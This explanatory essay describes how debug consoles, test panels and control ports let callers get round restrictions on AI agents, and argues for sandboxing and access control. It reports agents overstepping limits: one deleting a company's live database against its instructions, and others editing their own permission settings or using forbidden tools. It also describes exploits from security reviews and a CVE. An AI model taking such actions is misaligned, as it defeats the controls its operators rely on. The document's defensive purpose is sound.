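# How Developer Interfaces Undermine Restrictions on AI Agents, and How Sandboxing and Access Control Prevent It

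## How an AI agent is wrapped and restricted

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary code carries them out. The model only reads and writes text. The code around it, called the wrapper, also builds the model's input and applies any rules the developers set. People use agents to write programs, sort email, search company records and operate other software, so an agent often holds passwords and permissions with which it could do real damage.

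For that reason, developers restrict their agents. A restriction here is any rule meant to stop a user or an agent from causing some effect. A rule can work in the product's main window but fail elsewhere, because a test console, a debugging feature or a local control connection gives access to the same tools without applying the same check.

### The agent loop

Suppose a public library puts a chat assistant on its website and describes it as read-only. The wrapper has two tools, which are functions in its code that the model can select by name. One searches the catalogue. The other edits records, and the developers wrote it for library staff and left it in. The developers also keep a test panel, a page where they can check either tool by calling it directly, without a conversation. The panel is a developer interface, which is an entry point for building, testing, debugging or administering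 a system.

A reader asks the assistant whether the library has *Middlemarch* in large print. The question first goes to the wrapper, which assembles a longer text called the prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this step for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex's prompt is a list that includes general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the agent's surroundings and, at the end, the user's message. The library's prompt would contain an instruction to answer questions about the catalogue and never change a record, a description of both tools, and the reader's question.

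The model replies with either an answer for the reader or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives the values to run it with. Here it replies with a call to the search tool that gives a title and a format. The model cannot execute this call itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the developer's application runs the tools, except for certain ones, such as web search, that Anthropic's servers run. In the library's case, the wrapper reads the call and runs the matching function, which queries the catalogue database and gets back two copies.

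The wrapper then adds the call and its result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model, which may request another tool or write the final answer. Bolin notes that an agent can repeat this loop hundreds of times before it replies, and the user may see none of these steps. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines personal agents in which the product's settings and the messaging channel determine how much of the record reaches the user. Those agents can also start work without a message from the user, for instance when a timer goes off.

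Many products call the wrapper a harness, and some writers call it a scaffold. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that there is no settled definition. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) proposes four necessary elements: the loop, an interface to tools, management of what enters and leaves the model's input, and control mechanisms such as limits and checks.

Tools can also run outside the wrapper. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. In its specification, a host is the AI application, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of the host that connects to a server. The library could put its two catalogue tools on an MCP server and let several assistants share them. MCP is widely used. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released a new version in July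 2026, it counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits.

The tool call in this loop doesn't have to come from a model. The edit function runs when the wrapper passes it a suitable request, and a developer can produce one by pressing a button in the test panel. This makes the panel useful, but it also means that the instruction never to change a record doesn't restrict edits made from the panel, because no model receives the instruction before the function runs.

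### Five places for a restriction

The library wants to prevent readers from changing records. It could put that rule in one or more of five places.

| Place | In the library | Who operates it | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | A sentence telling the model never to change records | The assistant's developers | The developers; anyone whose text reaches the model can add competing instructions |
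| Options hidden in the user interface | A chat page with no edit button | The website's developers | The reader, whose own browser runs the page |
| Checks in the wrapper | Code that refuses the edit tool in public chats | The developers, or an administrator who manages the settings | Anyone who can change the code or its settings file, sometimes including the agent |
| A sandbox around the process | Limits on the files and network addresses that the wrapper can reach | Whoever runs the server | The server's administrator; in some products the user too |
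| Permissions at the database or service | A database account that can search and cannot write | The database administrator | The administrator, or anyone holding the administrator's password |

A restriction holds only against callers who have no route around the component that checks it. The prompt contains no such component at all.

### What instructions in the prompt can do

An instruction in the prompt is part of the model's input, like the user's question, and makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. If the model writes a call to the edit tool despite an instruction not to, and no other check exists, the wrapper runs the call. Pirch and colleagues say the text files that give personal agents their character and safety guidance likewise act as suggestions, which later text in the conversation can override.

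Instructions help, sometimes a great deal, but unevenly. In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, Hossain and Mahmud (2026) measured their effect in Dispach, a wrapper that lets an agent edit its own configuration. They chose six settings that the agent should never change, such as the folders it may write to. They then sent GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, direct requests that named the change and indirect requests that described a goal for which a forbidden change was the shortest way.

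With no protection, the model saved a forbidden change in 17 of 36 direct cases and 8 of 36 indirect ones. A prompt that listed the six settings by name reduced the direct cases to zero, but 10 of 36 indirect ones remained. A prompt that described the forbidden effects without naming the settings reduced the indirect cases to zero, but 19 direct ones remained. Using both texts together still let 4 of 36 through. The samples are small, with six wordings of each kind run repeatedly, but the contrast is hard to attribute to chance. Each prohibition worked on requests phrased in its own vocabulary, and a developer cannot know in advance which words users will choose.

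In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) gave models a list of permitted tools and explicitly banned all others. Across 200 tasks written to tempt the model towards a forbidden tool, Llama 3.1 8B still picked one in 4% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11.5% and Qwen 2.5 7B in 37%. These figures probably overstate how often a current product would do so, because the models are small or older and the test forced them to choose a tool when declining might have been the right response.

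A third experiment, reported in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), put an organization's rules in the prompt but withheld some of the facts needed to apply them. Violations fell from 286 of 300 risky cases to 122. Some of the remaining violations must have come more from missing information than from disregard for the rules. This is also a weakness of prompt rules, since a model can follow a rule only when it can tell that the rule applies.

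*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a storage volume containing the live database of PocketOS, a software company, and its backups. The agent was trying to fix a credential problem during routine work. Its instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. The story rests largely on the chief executive's account. If it is accurate, the agent did exactly what its instructions prohibited, and any checks between the agent and the hosting service failed to prevent the deletion.

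Stronger models may greatly reduce all these rates. But the prompt cannot block a call, and it has no effect on calls that don't come from the model.

### Restrictions outside the model

Hiding an option in the user interface is the weakest of the other four. The library's chat page is code that the server sends to the reader's browser. A reader with some technical knowledge can change that code or contact the server with a different program. Leaving out the edit button therefore prevents only accidents, unless the server also checks the requests it receives.

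A "read-only" label has the same weakness when it is only a description. MCP lets a server attach labels to its tools, including one that marks a tool as read-only. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project stressed in a March post that these labels are hints, since a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. The project recommends network controls or sandboxing where someone needs a guarantee. According to the specification, the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles, so that job falls to the people who build the applications.

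Code in the wrapper can also check each request against a rule before anything runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way. Its documentation lists three types of rule: deny, ask and allow. The wrapper checks them in that order and applies the first match, so an allow rule cannot make an exception to a deny rule. Text in the prompt can change what the model attempts, but not what the wrapper permits. If a rule denies a whole tool, the wrapper also removes that tool from the model's input. Uppala built a similar intermediary for MCP, which hides forbidden tools from the model and checks again when a call arrives, in case the model names a tool it was never shown.

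Hossain and Mahmud put such a check on Dispach's configuration tool. Their two main models attempted a forbidden change in 65 of 167 test cases, and none got through. The attempts matter because without them, the check might have had nothing to stop.

Hossain and Mahmud state that the check is limited because it runs inside one tool. An agent that also has a shell, a tool for running operating-system commands, can rewrite the configuration file directly. Anthropic similarly warns that a deny rule that matches shell commands by their text is not a security boundary around a program, because the same program can be run in another form that the rule does not match.

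Who can change the rules also matters. In Claude Code, a user who answers a permission question with "yes, and don't ask again" may be saving a new allow rule for later sessions. An organization can prevent some changes through centrally managed settings that users cannot override. In Dispach, a user asked the agent to create a file in a folder where it lacked write permission, and the agent added the folder to its own list of permitted locations and continued.

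The difficulty arises partly because many wrappers keep the rules, the tools and the model's working material in one place. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user of a computer and the wrapper to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which should enforce its rules whatever the user does. But in all four personal agents they tested, the code that controls access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text.

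A sandbox moves enforcement outside the program, typically to the operating system, which limits the files, networks and other processes the program can reach. It may not cover every tool an agent uses. Bolin explains that Codex's sandbox applies only to the shell tool that comes with Codex, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Stronger enforcement also does not always mean tighter control over users. A guide to Claude Code from the University of Vermont notes that the operating system applies the sandbox's file rules whatever a command does, but that users can widen what the sandbox lets them read. By contrast, an administrator's deny rule in the wrapper cannot be overridden.

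A sandbox would help the library less than one might expect, because the search and edit tools use the same connection to the catalogue database. A limit on network addresses cannot block edits without also blocking searches.

The database can enforce the restriction itself. If the assistant connects through a read-only account, an edit fails whether a model, a reader or a developer at the test panel requested it. Uppala draws the same comparison, noting that applications rely on the database to enforce permissions on individual rows rather than sending it polite instructions. However, the library's wrapper also contains an edit tool, which needs write permission to work. If that tool shares an account with the wrapper's other tool, the database will accept any edit the wrapper sends.

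### Ports, local addresses and vulnerability numbers

The library's wrapper, test panel and database exchange messages over network connections, even if they all run on one computer. A port is a number that identifies which program on a computer should receive an incoming connection. Loopback is the set of addresses a computer uses to connect to itself, usually through 127.0.0.1 or the name localhost. If the test panel accepts connections only on loopback, another machine cannot connect to it directly.

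That setting is easy to undo. In one of Hossain and Mahmud's indirect requests, the user wanted to reach the agent from a laptop on the same wifi and didn't mention the setting. With no protection in place, GPT-5.6 Luna moved the agent from loopback to an address open to other machines in 5 of 6 attempts.

A WebSocket is a connection that stays open so that both ends can send messages at any time, which suits a program that reports progress while it works. OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, relies on WebSockets. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes its central component, the gateway, as a server that accepts WebSocket connections on port 18789 and passes commands between the agent, the messaging apps and the user's machine. The gateway is a control interface, an entry point through which a caller can start, command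 or reconfigure an agent, so it has to verify the caller's identity before carrying out a request.

A reported flaw in a product like this usually receives a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so that vendors, researchers and customers can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Many entries also carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which takes account of how an attacker can reach the flaw, what access the attacker needs beforehand and how much harm can follow. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are rated high, and scores of 9.0 or above are rated critical. The published figure is normally a base score, which doesn't account for how a particular organization has set up the product.

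## When a restriction is a security boundary

A restriction is a security boundary against a caller if every route from that caller to the restricted effect passes through a check that the caller cannot skip or alter. The component that performs the check and can refuse the request is called the enforcement point.

The effect is whatever somebody wants to prevent, such as a change to a catalogue record, and is broader than the use of one button or tool. The caller is a person or program with stated abilities. The same rule can be a boundary against a reader on the library's wifi and no obstacle to a developer who holds the database password. A route is any chain of programs and connections through which the caller's request can lead to the effect.

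A caller can skip a check by taking a route without it, or alter the check by changing its code, its settings or the facts it relies on. The Dispach agent altered a check when it added a folder to its own list of permitted locations. A restriction fails the test if even one route is unchecked, however good the checks on the other routes are.

### Reference monitors and complete mediation

These requirements date from the 1970s, when organizations had begun to share one large computer among many users. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same machine, and it had a panel study how to stop a legitimate user from deliberately reading or changing forbidden data. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), based its answer on a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use data, a device or another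 program against a list of what the user behind the attempt may do.

Anderson required the check to be tamper proof, to run on every attempt, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The size requirement addresses an assumption in the test above, that the check gives the right answer when it runs.

Some programs may need to run with the checks suspended. Anderson's rule counted such programs as part of the security mechanism, so they too had to be tamper proof and small enough to verify. A Honeywell system of the time didn't meet this requirement. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check while handling input and output for the user. That made the operating system part of the mechanism, and nobody could verify its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. By the same rule, a test panel that runs tools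 without the wrapper's checks is part of a product's security mechanism, even if its developers think of it as a convenience.

One of Anderson's examples resembles the library's assistant. A system that only answers database queries could be secure on existing hardware if the query program checked every reference to the database and users could use nothing else on the machine. The main remaining risk was that somebody who built or maintained the system would leave a hidden way in. The concept also assumes that the system already knows who each user is and that other measures protect the terminals and communication lines.

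Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing such mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. They applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, so it covers test consoles and debugging features. They concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and that designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed.

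Their principle of least privilege says that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. This limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to examine if somebody misuses a privilege. The library's public assistant only needs to search. If the developers had given it no edit tool and no write permission, a missing check could not have led to an edit.

Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege had become a staple of security practice while complete mediation had "failed to thrive". One plausible reason is that complete mediation requires somebody to know the whole system, whereas an administrator can apply least privilege to one account at a time.

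### Three routes to the catalogue

Suppose the library has moved its search and edit tools to a shared MCP server, which uses a database account with write permission. A reader on the library's wifi now has three possible routes to an edit:

- The reader can ask for the edit in the chat, where the model may write a tool call that the wrapper passes to the server.
- The reader can open the test panel, which sends requests to the server without a model.
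- The reader can run a separate program that contacts the server directly.

The developers add two checks. The wrapper blocks the edit tool in public chats, and the test panel requires a staff login. Both checks work as intended, but the server runs any valid request it receives, because its developers assumed that only the wrapper and the panel would contact it. The reader can still change a record, so the restriction is not a security boundary against them.

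The two checks still prevent accidental edits and stop readers who don't know about the server. Saltzer and Schroeder called such controls mistake-prevention features, and thought it wrong to claim that a system with only these features provides any security.

Now suppose the library gives the server a database account that can search but cannot write, and takes out the other two checks.

| Route to an edit | With checks in the wrapper and the panel | With only a read-only database account |
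|---|---|---|
| Chat | The wrapper refuses | The database refuses |
| Test panel | The login page refuses | The database refuses |
| Direct call to the server | The edit succeeds | The database refuses |

The database is a better place to enforce the restriction because all three routes end there. It also doesn't need to identify who sent a request, since nobody may write through that account. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that services that carry out an agent's requests enforce their own permissions.

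The change stops the edit tool from working for anyone, so staff need a separate cataloguing program with its own account. That program is a fourth possible route for the reader, so it needs a check too.

The reader might also be able to change the permission itself. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, finding out whether a user called O'Hara can get at a file means asking whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on. In the library, the read-only account protects very little if somebody left the old write password in a settings file that readers can open.

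### Finding all the routes

The library example lists its routes in advance, but in a real product somebody has to find them. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that unwanted access paths go unnoticed because people seldom try them in normal work. Anderson wrote that a team of testers can reveal flaws by attacking a system, but that if they find none, the system's security is still unknown.

*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) shows how much a count of the paths from agents to a system can change. Son built an experimental operating system whose kernel checks agents' tool calls. The first version of the paper reported 123 paths and said that the kernel checked all of them. For a later version, Son rebuilt the test, withdrew that claim, and counted 59 paths. Eighteen of these are functions that the system offers to agents, which run in a sandbox based on WebAssembly, a portable format for programs.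 Fifteen of the functions go through the check and the other three only read. Another 20 paths are the registered MCP tools, which all go through the check. The remaining 21 are system calls, which ordinary programs use to request services from the kernel. Eight of them go through the check, seven touch nothing that needs protection, and six reach protected resources unchecked.

Son's sandbox doesn't let agents make system calls, so if the sandbox works correctly, the restriction is a security boundary against an agent inside it, but not against an ordinary program on the same machine. The percentage of checked paths alone would hide this difference.

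Several recent designs try to remove the other routes so that nobody has to rely on a complete list. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) treats mediation as complete only if the agent has no other way to act, and uses isolation to meet that condition. *Kairos* (2026) also isolates the agent and checks everything that crosses the edge of its environment, on the grounds that a monitor in the code that dispatches tool calls detects only the actions an agent declares. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a broker checks each change to a cloud system, and every path that could make such a change accepts only the broker's credentials. This resembles the library's database, except that authorized changes remain possible.

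Other designs assume that no call can bypass the check. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a proxy, a program that sits between the model and the tool server and checks each call. Its claim to complete mediation depends on the proxy being the only path to the server. In the library, a proxy like this would check calls made through the chat, but it would cover the direct call only if the server refused all connections except the proxy's.

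Current coding agents often fall well short of either arrangement. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that rules in the prompt meet none of Anderson's requirements and that many other checks cover only one tool, so a second tool can produce the effect the first one blocked.

### When the check sees the wrong caller

The library might want staff to edit records through the assistant after all. It could restore the write account and put a check in the MCP server, where the chat, the panel and direct calls all arrive. But a request from the chat reaches the server under the wrapper's name, whether a librarian or a reader is typing. If the server accepts edits from the wrapper, readers may be able to edit records too.

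Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes this problem through a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. To let the compiler record statistics, the company gave it permission to write to a directory that also held billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and chose it for the debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

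The operating system checked this access against the compiler's authority, but the request came from a customer who lacked that authority. Hardy attributed the failure to the compiler running with authority from two sources and having no way to state which one it was using. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks authority induces it to use its own.

Hardy considered having the compiler reject certain file names but found no workable rule. Customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, a few people could legitimately write to the compiler's own directory, and the list of sensitive files would keep growing. The compiler's output code was correct until somebody gave the compiler an extra permission. The same can happen to an edit tool that is harmless in a staff program and is later reused in a public assistant.

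Hardy required that a program acting for several parties use the right party's authority for each action. Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two, and the rules grew complicated. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify a resource and permit its use. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use a separate one for its statistics. A customer with no capability for the billing file would be unable to give the compiler one. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved in a formal model of programs that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different.

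The idea applies to agents with little change. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a set R of permitted (party, resource) pairs. An agent becomes a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for a user and R contains (agent, resource) but not (user, resource). In the paper's example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salaries, and the agent answers because it does have access.

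Agents also make the problem harder in some respects. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, and that authority may pass through people, several agents and outside services before an action occurs. The harmful request may also come from an email or document the agent reads. The last service in the chain can verify which program is calling but cannot tell that the email prompted the call.

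Choosing which tools an agent may use doesn't restrict how the agent uses them. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three software toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three let developers limit the tools on offer, but by default none checks whether a call is allowed with the values the model supplied. An agent with permission to issue refunds could therefore send one to the wrong account, as long as the request was correctly formatted.

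Mellafe Zuvic tested this in LangChain with a simulated shop and a fixed, unauthorized request to change the account that received the shop's money. LangChain's default code made the change. A separate check refused the same request after comparing the account with a list that the model could not influence. The audit describes LangChain's defaults, and developers can add such a check themselves. The audit also illustrates why Anderson wanted small, testable mechanisms, because a test suite caught an error in an early version of Mellafe Zuvic's check that let through a payment amount that was not a valid number.

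### Hidden, disabled, unreachable and forbidden

Developers may mean different things when they say that users "can't" reach a feature. A hidden edit tool, for example, still runs for anyone who learns how to send it a request.

If the library disables the tool, a request to use it fails because the code will not run. This can be a real and often simple boundary, but it lasts only until someone re-enables the tool. The O'Hara question therefore applies to whoever can change that setting, including an agent that can edit its own configuration.

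An unreachable tool is enabled and would run if called, but the caller cannot connect to it. The library could make a tool unreachable by having the MCP server accept connections only on loopback. This protection could fail if the network setup changes, or if a program that can connect to the server forwards the reader's requests. The wrapper forwards them, and the test panel may too.

An edit is forbidden when an enforcement point receives the request and refuses it. Only this arrangement lets the tool stay available to staff while readers use the same connection. It requires more than the others because the enforcement point has to identify the caller correctly and apply the right rule.

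A common mistake is to believe that a feature is forbidden when it is only hidden. This happens when the caller controls the program that applies the rule. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of software flaw maintained by the nonprofit MITRE, lists this as *CWE-602* and defines it as a server relying on the client (the program at the user's end) for a mechanism that is supposed to protect the server.

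In one of MITRE's examples, a client checks the user's password with the server and, if the password is right, sends a request to change the user's address. The server accepts the request without confirming that the password check took place, so an attacker can modify the client to skip the check and still change the address. MITRE also cites a 2022 study that reported 56 vulnerabilities in industrial control equipment from ten vendors. Several of the vendors had made the same error of leaving authentication to the client.

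The fix is to repeat every such check on the server. MITRE also recommends managing trust in one central place when a product has many communication channels, because it is easy to forget the check on one of them. Checks in the client are still useful because they give the user quick feedback and slightly reduce the server's load. They can also help expose an attack, since a request that reaches the server when the official client would have blocked it suggests that somebody is using a different client.

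In the library's case, the missing edit button is a rule in the client. The wrapper's check runs on the library's own machine, so a reader cannot alter it. But the wrapper is itself a client of the MCP server, so relying on it to check requests for the server repeats the mistake of trusting a client to enforce a restriction. On a personal computer, the wrapper's check can be even closer to a rule in the client, because the user, and sometimes the agent, may control the machine that runs it.

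### The case for leaving an interface undocumented

A team that finds an unchecked test interface in its product may decide to leave it alone, on the grounds that nobody outside knows about it. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. A caller can use the interface only after learning that it exists and what requests it accepts.
2. At present only the developers know this.
3. Outsiders will not find out for as long as the interface remains in the product.
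4. If someone did try to find out, the effort would cost more than the result is worth.

The conclusion is that the interface needs no check.

Using a developer interface deliberately requires knowing about it, but a person or agent can learn about it easily and without planning an attack. For example, an agent that can read a product's files may find the interface while looking for a way to finish its task.

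The claim that only developers know about the interface is plausible for a program that runs on one private server, but much less plausible for software that customers install, since every copy contains the interface. Saltzer and Schroeder thought it unrealistic to keep the design of any widely distributed system secret. Tymshare presumably hadn't advertised the name of its billing file, but a customer still learned it.

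It is harder to show that an interface will stay secret than that it is secret now, because developers leave, and source code and error messages reach people outside the team. A leaked password is easy to replace, but once people know an interface exists, the team has to change the product and customers have to install the new version.

The most serious of the four arguments is that a restriction takes effort to bypass. Saltzer and Schroeder called this the work factor, the effort needed to get past a mechanism compared with an attacker's resources. It is easy to calculate for a password. Four letters allow 26⁴, or 456,976, combinations, which would take a person a long time to type but a computer making a million guesses a second less than half a second to try. Nobody can do a similar calculation for an undocumented interface, because the time needed to find it depends on who looks and where.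 Only one person may have to do the work, since everyone else can use the discovery once it is published.

Secrecy can still help. Saltzer and Schroeder listed ignorance, alongside contracts and barbed wire, among the outside measures that may provide some of the protection a system needs. The best case for secrecy is in a footnote to their article, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in the lecture slides *Principles*. Some people, especially those used to military security, agree that a mechanism should not depend on ignorance but would still keep its design secret, because an attacker then needs more resources and, above all, runs a greater risk of detection. Someone who doesn't know which requests an interface accepts will probably send many wrong ones, and an alert administrator may notice them.

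Saltzer and Schroeder reply with the principle of open design. Protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to keep secret than a design. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check that it is adequate. Keeping the design secret reduces this review and delays attackers for an unknown length of time.

The military argument also concerns a mechanism that would work even if everyone knew how it was built, and an unchecked test interface has no such mechanism. The added risk of detection matters only if somebody records and reads the failed requests, and a team that has forgotten about an interface is unlikely to be watching it. Without a proper login, any reader who finds the library's test panel can edit the catalogue. Once the library adds one, it can reasonably leave the panel out of the public manual as well.

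## Developer interfaces left in working products

The harm a missing login on the library's test panel could cause depends on what the panel lets a caller do. Developer interfaces can give a caller four kinds of authority.

| Authority | What a caller can do | In the library |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal state | Read settings, conversations, logs or the values a program is working with | A page showing every prompt and tool result |
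| Invoke tools | Run the system's existing tools with values of the caller's choice | The test panel |
| Run code | Give the program new instructions, which run with its privileges | A console that accepts Python |
| Change policy | Alter the permissions, instructions or accounts that other checks depend on | A page for editing the wrapper's list of blocked tools |

Many debugging tools combine several of these functions. Oracle's *Trace, Test, and Troubleshoot Agentic Workflows with the Debugger* describes one for AI Agent Studio, its product for building agents. A developer can follow a run step by step, inspect each step's inputs and outputs, pause the run, and override a step's configuration. A team that gives a colleague access to read a trace should therefore check whether that access permits changes.

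One kind of authority can also lead to another. The state that an interface reveals may include a password. Code run through the interface can usually read state and edit settings unless a sandbox prevents it. Someone who can change policy can unblock a tool and then call it.

### Why teams build them and why they stay

Agents are hard to debug from the outside because a wrong answer gives little sign of which tool call caused it. To help with this, Agno, a toolkit for building agents, has a debug mode that shows the messages sent to the model, the replies, and each tool call with its result, according to Agno's *Debugging Agents*. Developers can also call a tool directly with MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, so they do not have to get a model to make the same call twice.

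Some companies deliberately offer far more authority than this. JetBrains' *Agentic debugging* explains how an outside AI agent can control the debugger in IntelliJ IDEA, a programming environment. The agent can step through a program, inspect its variables and run code by evaluating expressions. JetBrains' reason is that some faults, such as a wrong value that appears only while the program runs, are hard to find in source code and logs.

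An interface meant for developers becomes dangerous when other people can reach it. MITRE's *CWE-489* covers products released with debugging code still active. The entry dates from 2006, so the mistake is much older than AI agents. Sometimes a team forgets to remove a debugging application from a live server. In other cases, developers accidentally ship a back door they wrote for testing, which nobody considered when designing or testing the product.

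In MITRE's example, a login page skips the password check when someone requests debug mode. Active debug code can leak details about a server or, at worst, give an attacker complete control of it. MITRE recommends removing the code before deployment. It rates automated source code analysis as highly effective at finding this weakness, though such tools catch only some instances.

Developers can easily forget to turn off a debug feature that depends on one setting. In Agno, a single environment variable, a value that a program reads from its surroundings, turns on debug mode everywhere. A developer who copies all the settings from a test machine to a live server would copy that one too. Google's *ADK CLI documentation* lists an option that makes a server also offer the developers' web interface.

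Teams keep other interfaces because they still need them to diagnose faults that occur only in the live product. MITRE's remedy doesn't suit these interfaces. They need a login and should have no more authority than the diagnosis requires.

### From an error page to the staff directory

An attacker can sometimes take over a system through an interface that only reveals its state. In *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, Rehme, Piontek and Marx describe a review by their firm, Security Research Labs, of an AI assistant that a large, unnamed organization had made publicly accessible. The assistant's server used Django, a framework for building websites in Python, and somebody had left Django's debug mode on.

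In debug mode, an unhandled error produces a page meant for the programmer, which shows the values of the variables involved and the server's environment variables. Anyone on the internet could cause such an error without logging in. The page that Rehme and colleagues received listed every address the server responded to, including undocumented ones. It also contained the developers' instructions to the model and the administrator's username and password.

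The researchers used these to log in to Django's standard administration panel, which had no second login step. They could then read every conversation and uploaded file, create or delete accounts, and change the agent's configuration. The panel also displayed tokens from Microsoft Entra ID, which managed the organization's staff logins. Such a token lets a program act for a user without the user's password. One token had permission to read every profile in the organization's directory, which held millions of accounts, and a test request confirmed that it worked.

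The organization has since fixed these problems. No step involved a model, so prompt instructions and checks on the agent's tool calls could not have helped.

Turning off debug mode alone would have left the panel open because, as Rehme and colleagues remark, anyone could have found the password on a public list of the most common ones. A second login step might have stopped them at the panel, and tokens with narrower permissions would have protected the directory.

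They attribute the mistake to pressure to launch quickly, which keeps developers focused on the model rather than the ordinary software around it. One case can't establish that AI projects make this mistake more often than other web projects. They also argue, more convincingly, that a forgotten setting on an assistant's server can expose much more than the same setting on an ordinary website, because an assistant needs access to documents, calendars and identity systems to do its work.

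### Running tools without the model

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a debug feature that called tools directly, like the library's test panel. In 2025 the IBM Research team ran penetration tests, which are authorized attacks meant to find weaknesses, on two proprietary agent products. One was a platform for building chat agents, part of a larger AI service. Its users could combine ready-made tools, write their own in Python, and publish the finished agent at a public web address.

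The testers acted as an ordinary user of the platform, who was allowed to design agents and define tools. They wanted to find out whether such a user could gain access to systems or data beyond what an agent was supposed to have. They excluded the trivial case of a user who deliberately publishes a harmful agent. They had the source code for the other product, an assistant that fixes bugs on GitHub, but don't mention having it for the platform.

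The platform's tool builder included a debug interface so that users could test the tools they had written. The interface ran a tool with any values the user entered. The request went straight to the tool without passing through the model, so safety training or filtering at the model had no effect on it.

The model also did little to stop the testers. When they asked it for code that would give them remote control of the environment, it identified the code as potentially unsafe but still wrote and ran it.

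The tools ran in a container, which is supposed to isolate a program from the rest of the machine. Eykholt and colleagues found that the isolation was weak. The container could connect to any outside address, had little filtering of system calls, and could access sensitive resources on the host machine. It also held security certificates, internal system information and the addresses of internal services. Data remained in storage from one container to the next, so one user might have been able to read data left by another user's run.

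The developers had designed the platform as a development playground and assumed users would add suitable safeguards before putting an agent into production. That division of responsibility may be fair for the agent's own behaviour, but users couldn't repair the container or restrict the network around it, because both belonged to the platform.

In the reviews that followed the two tests, Eykholt and colleagues also encountered the assumption that the existing cloud infrastructure was secure enough because it had already hosted other applications. Its monitoring didn't flag the attacks because the agents' actions came from trusted internal services instead of outside addresses. This resembles the confused deputy problem, because the monitoring identified the program that made a request but not the person behind it.

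Removing the debug interface would not have made the platform safe, because users could also run Python through the agent, a feature the platform offered. Safety depended on restricting what their code could reach, and only the container and the network could enforce that. Eykholt and colleagues gave the findings to the people responsible for the product but don't report what was repaired.

### A debug option in place of a login

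SmythOS, an open-source runtime (a program that executes agents), contains a close counterpart to MITRE's example of a login page that skips the password check. According to the project, security is built in and every operation requires authorization through its access-control system.

The runtime also recognizes two debugging headers, which are labelled fields sent with a web request. A remote caller can manipulate these headers so that the runtime fails to authenticate the request properly, according to *CVE-2026-7022 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

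A header is a poor way to recognize a developer because the caller writes it. Unless the server also checks for something only a developer has, such as a key, any caller can pass as a developer by sending the header.

It is harder to tell which versions are safe. NVD lists versions up to 0.0.15 as affected and adds that SmythOS did not respond to an early report of the flaw. But SmythOS's *Security Policy* lists versions from 1.4 onwards as supported, so NVD's number probably doesn't match the release a current user has.

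Mend.io's *CVE-2026-7022* (2026) links the flaw to versions of the runtime's published package from 1.5.0 up to but not including 1.8.1, and suggests updating to 1.8.1. But OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-7022* (2026) lists no fix or workaround from the vendor.

None of these entries cites an advisory from SmythOS. Mend.io's suggestion may well be right, but an organization that depends on the runtime would have to confirm it by examining or testing version 1.8.1. Until then, the organization could place a proxy in front of the runtime to strip the debugging headers from outside requests, provided that callers cannot bypass the proxy.

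### Repeated repairs to one interface

Google publishes fixes for its Agent Development Kit (ADK), an open-source toolkit for building agents. The toolkit's developer interface still needed at least five security fixes in 2026.

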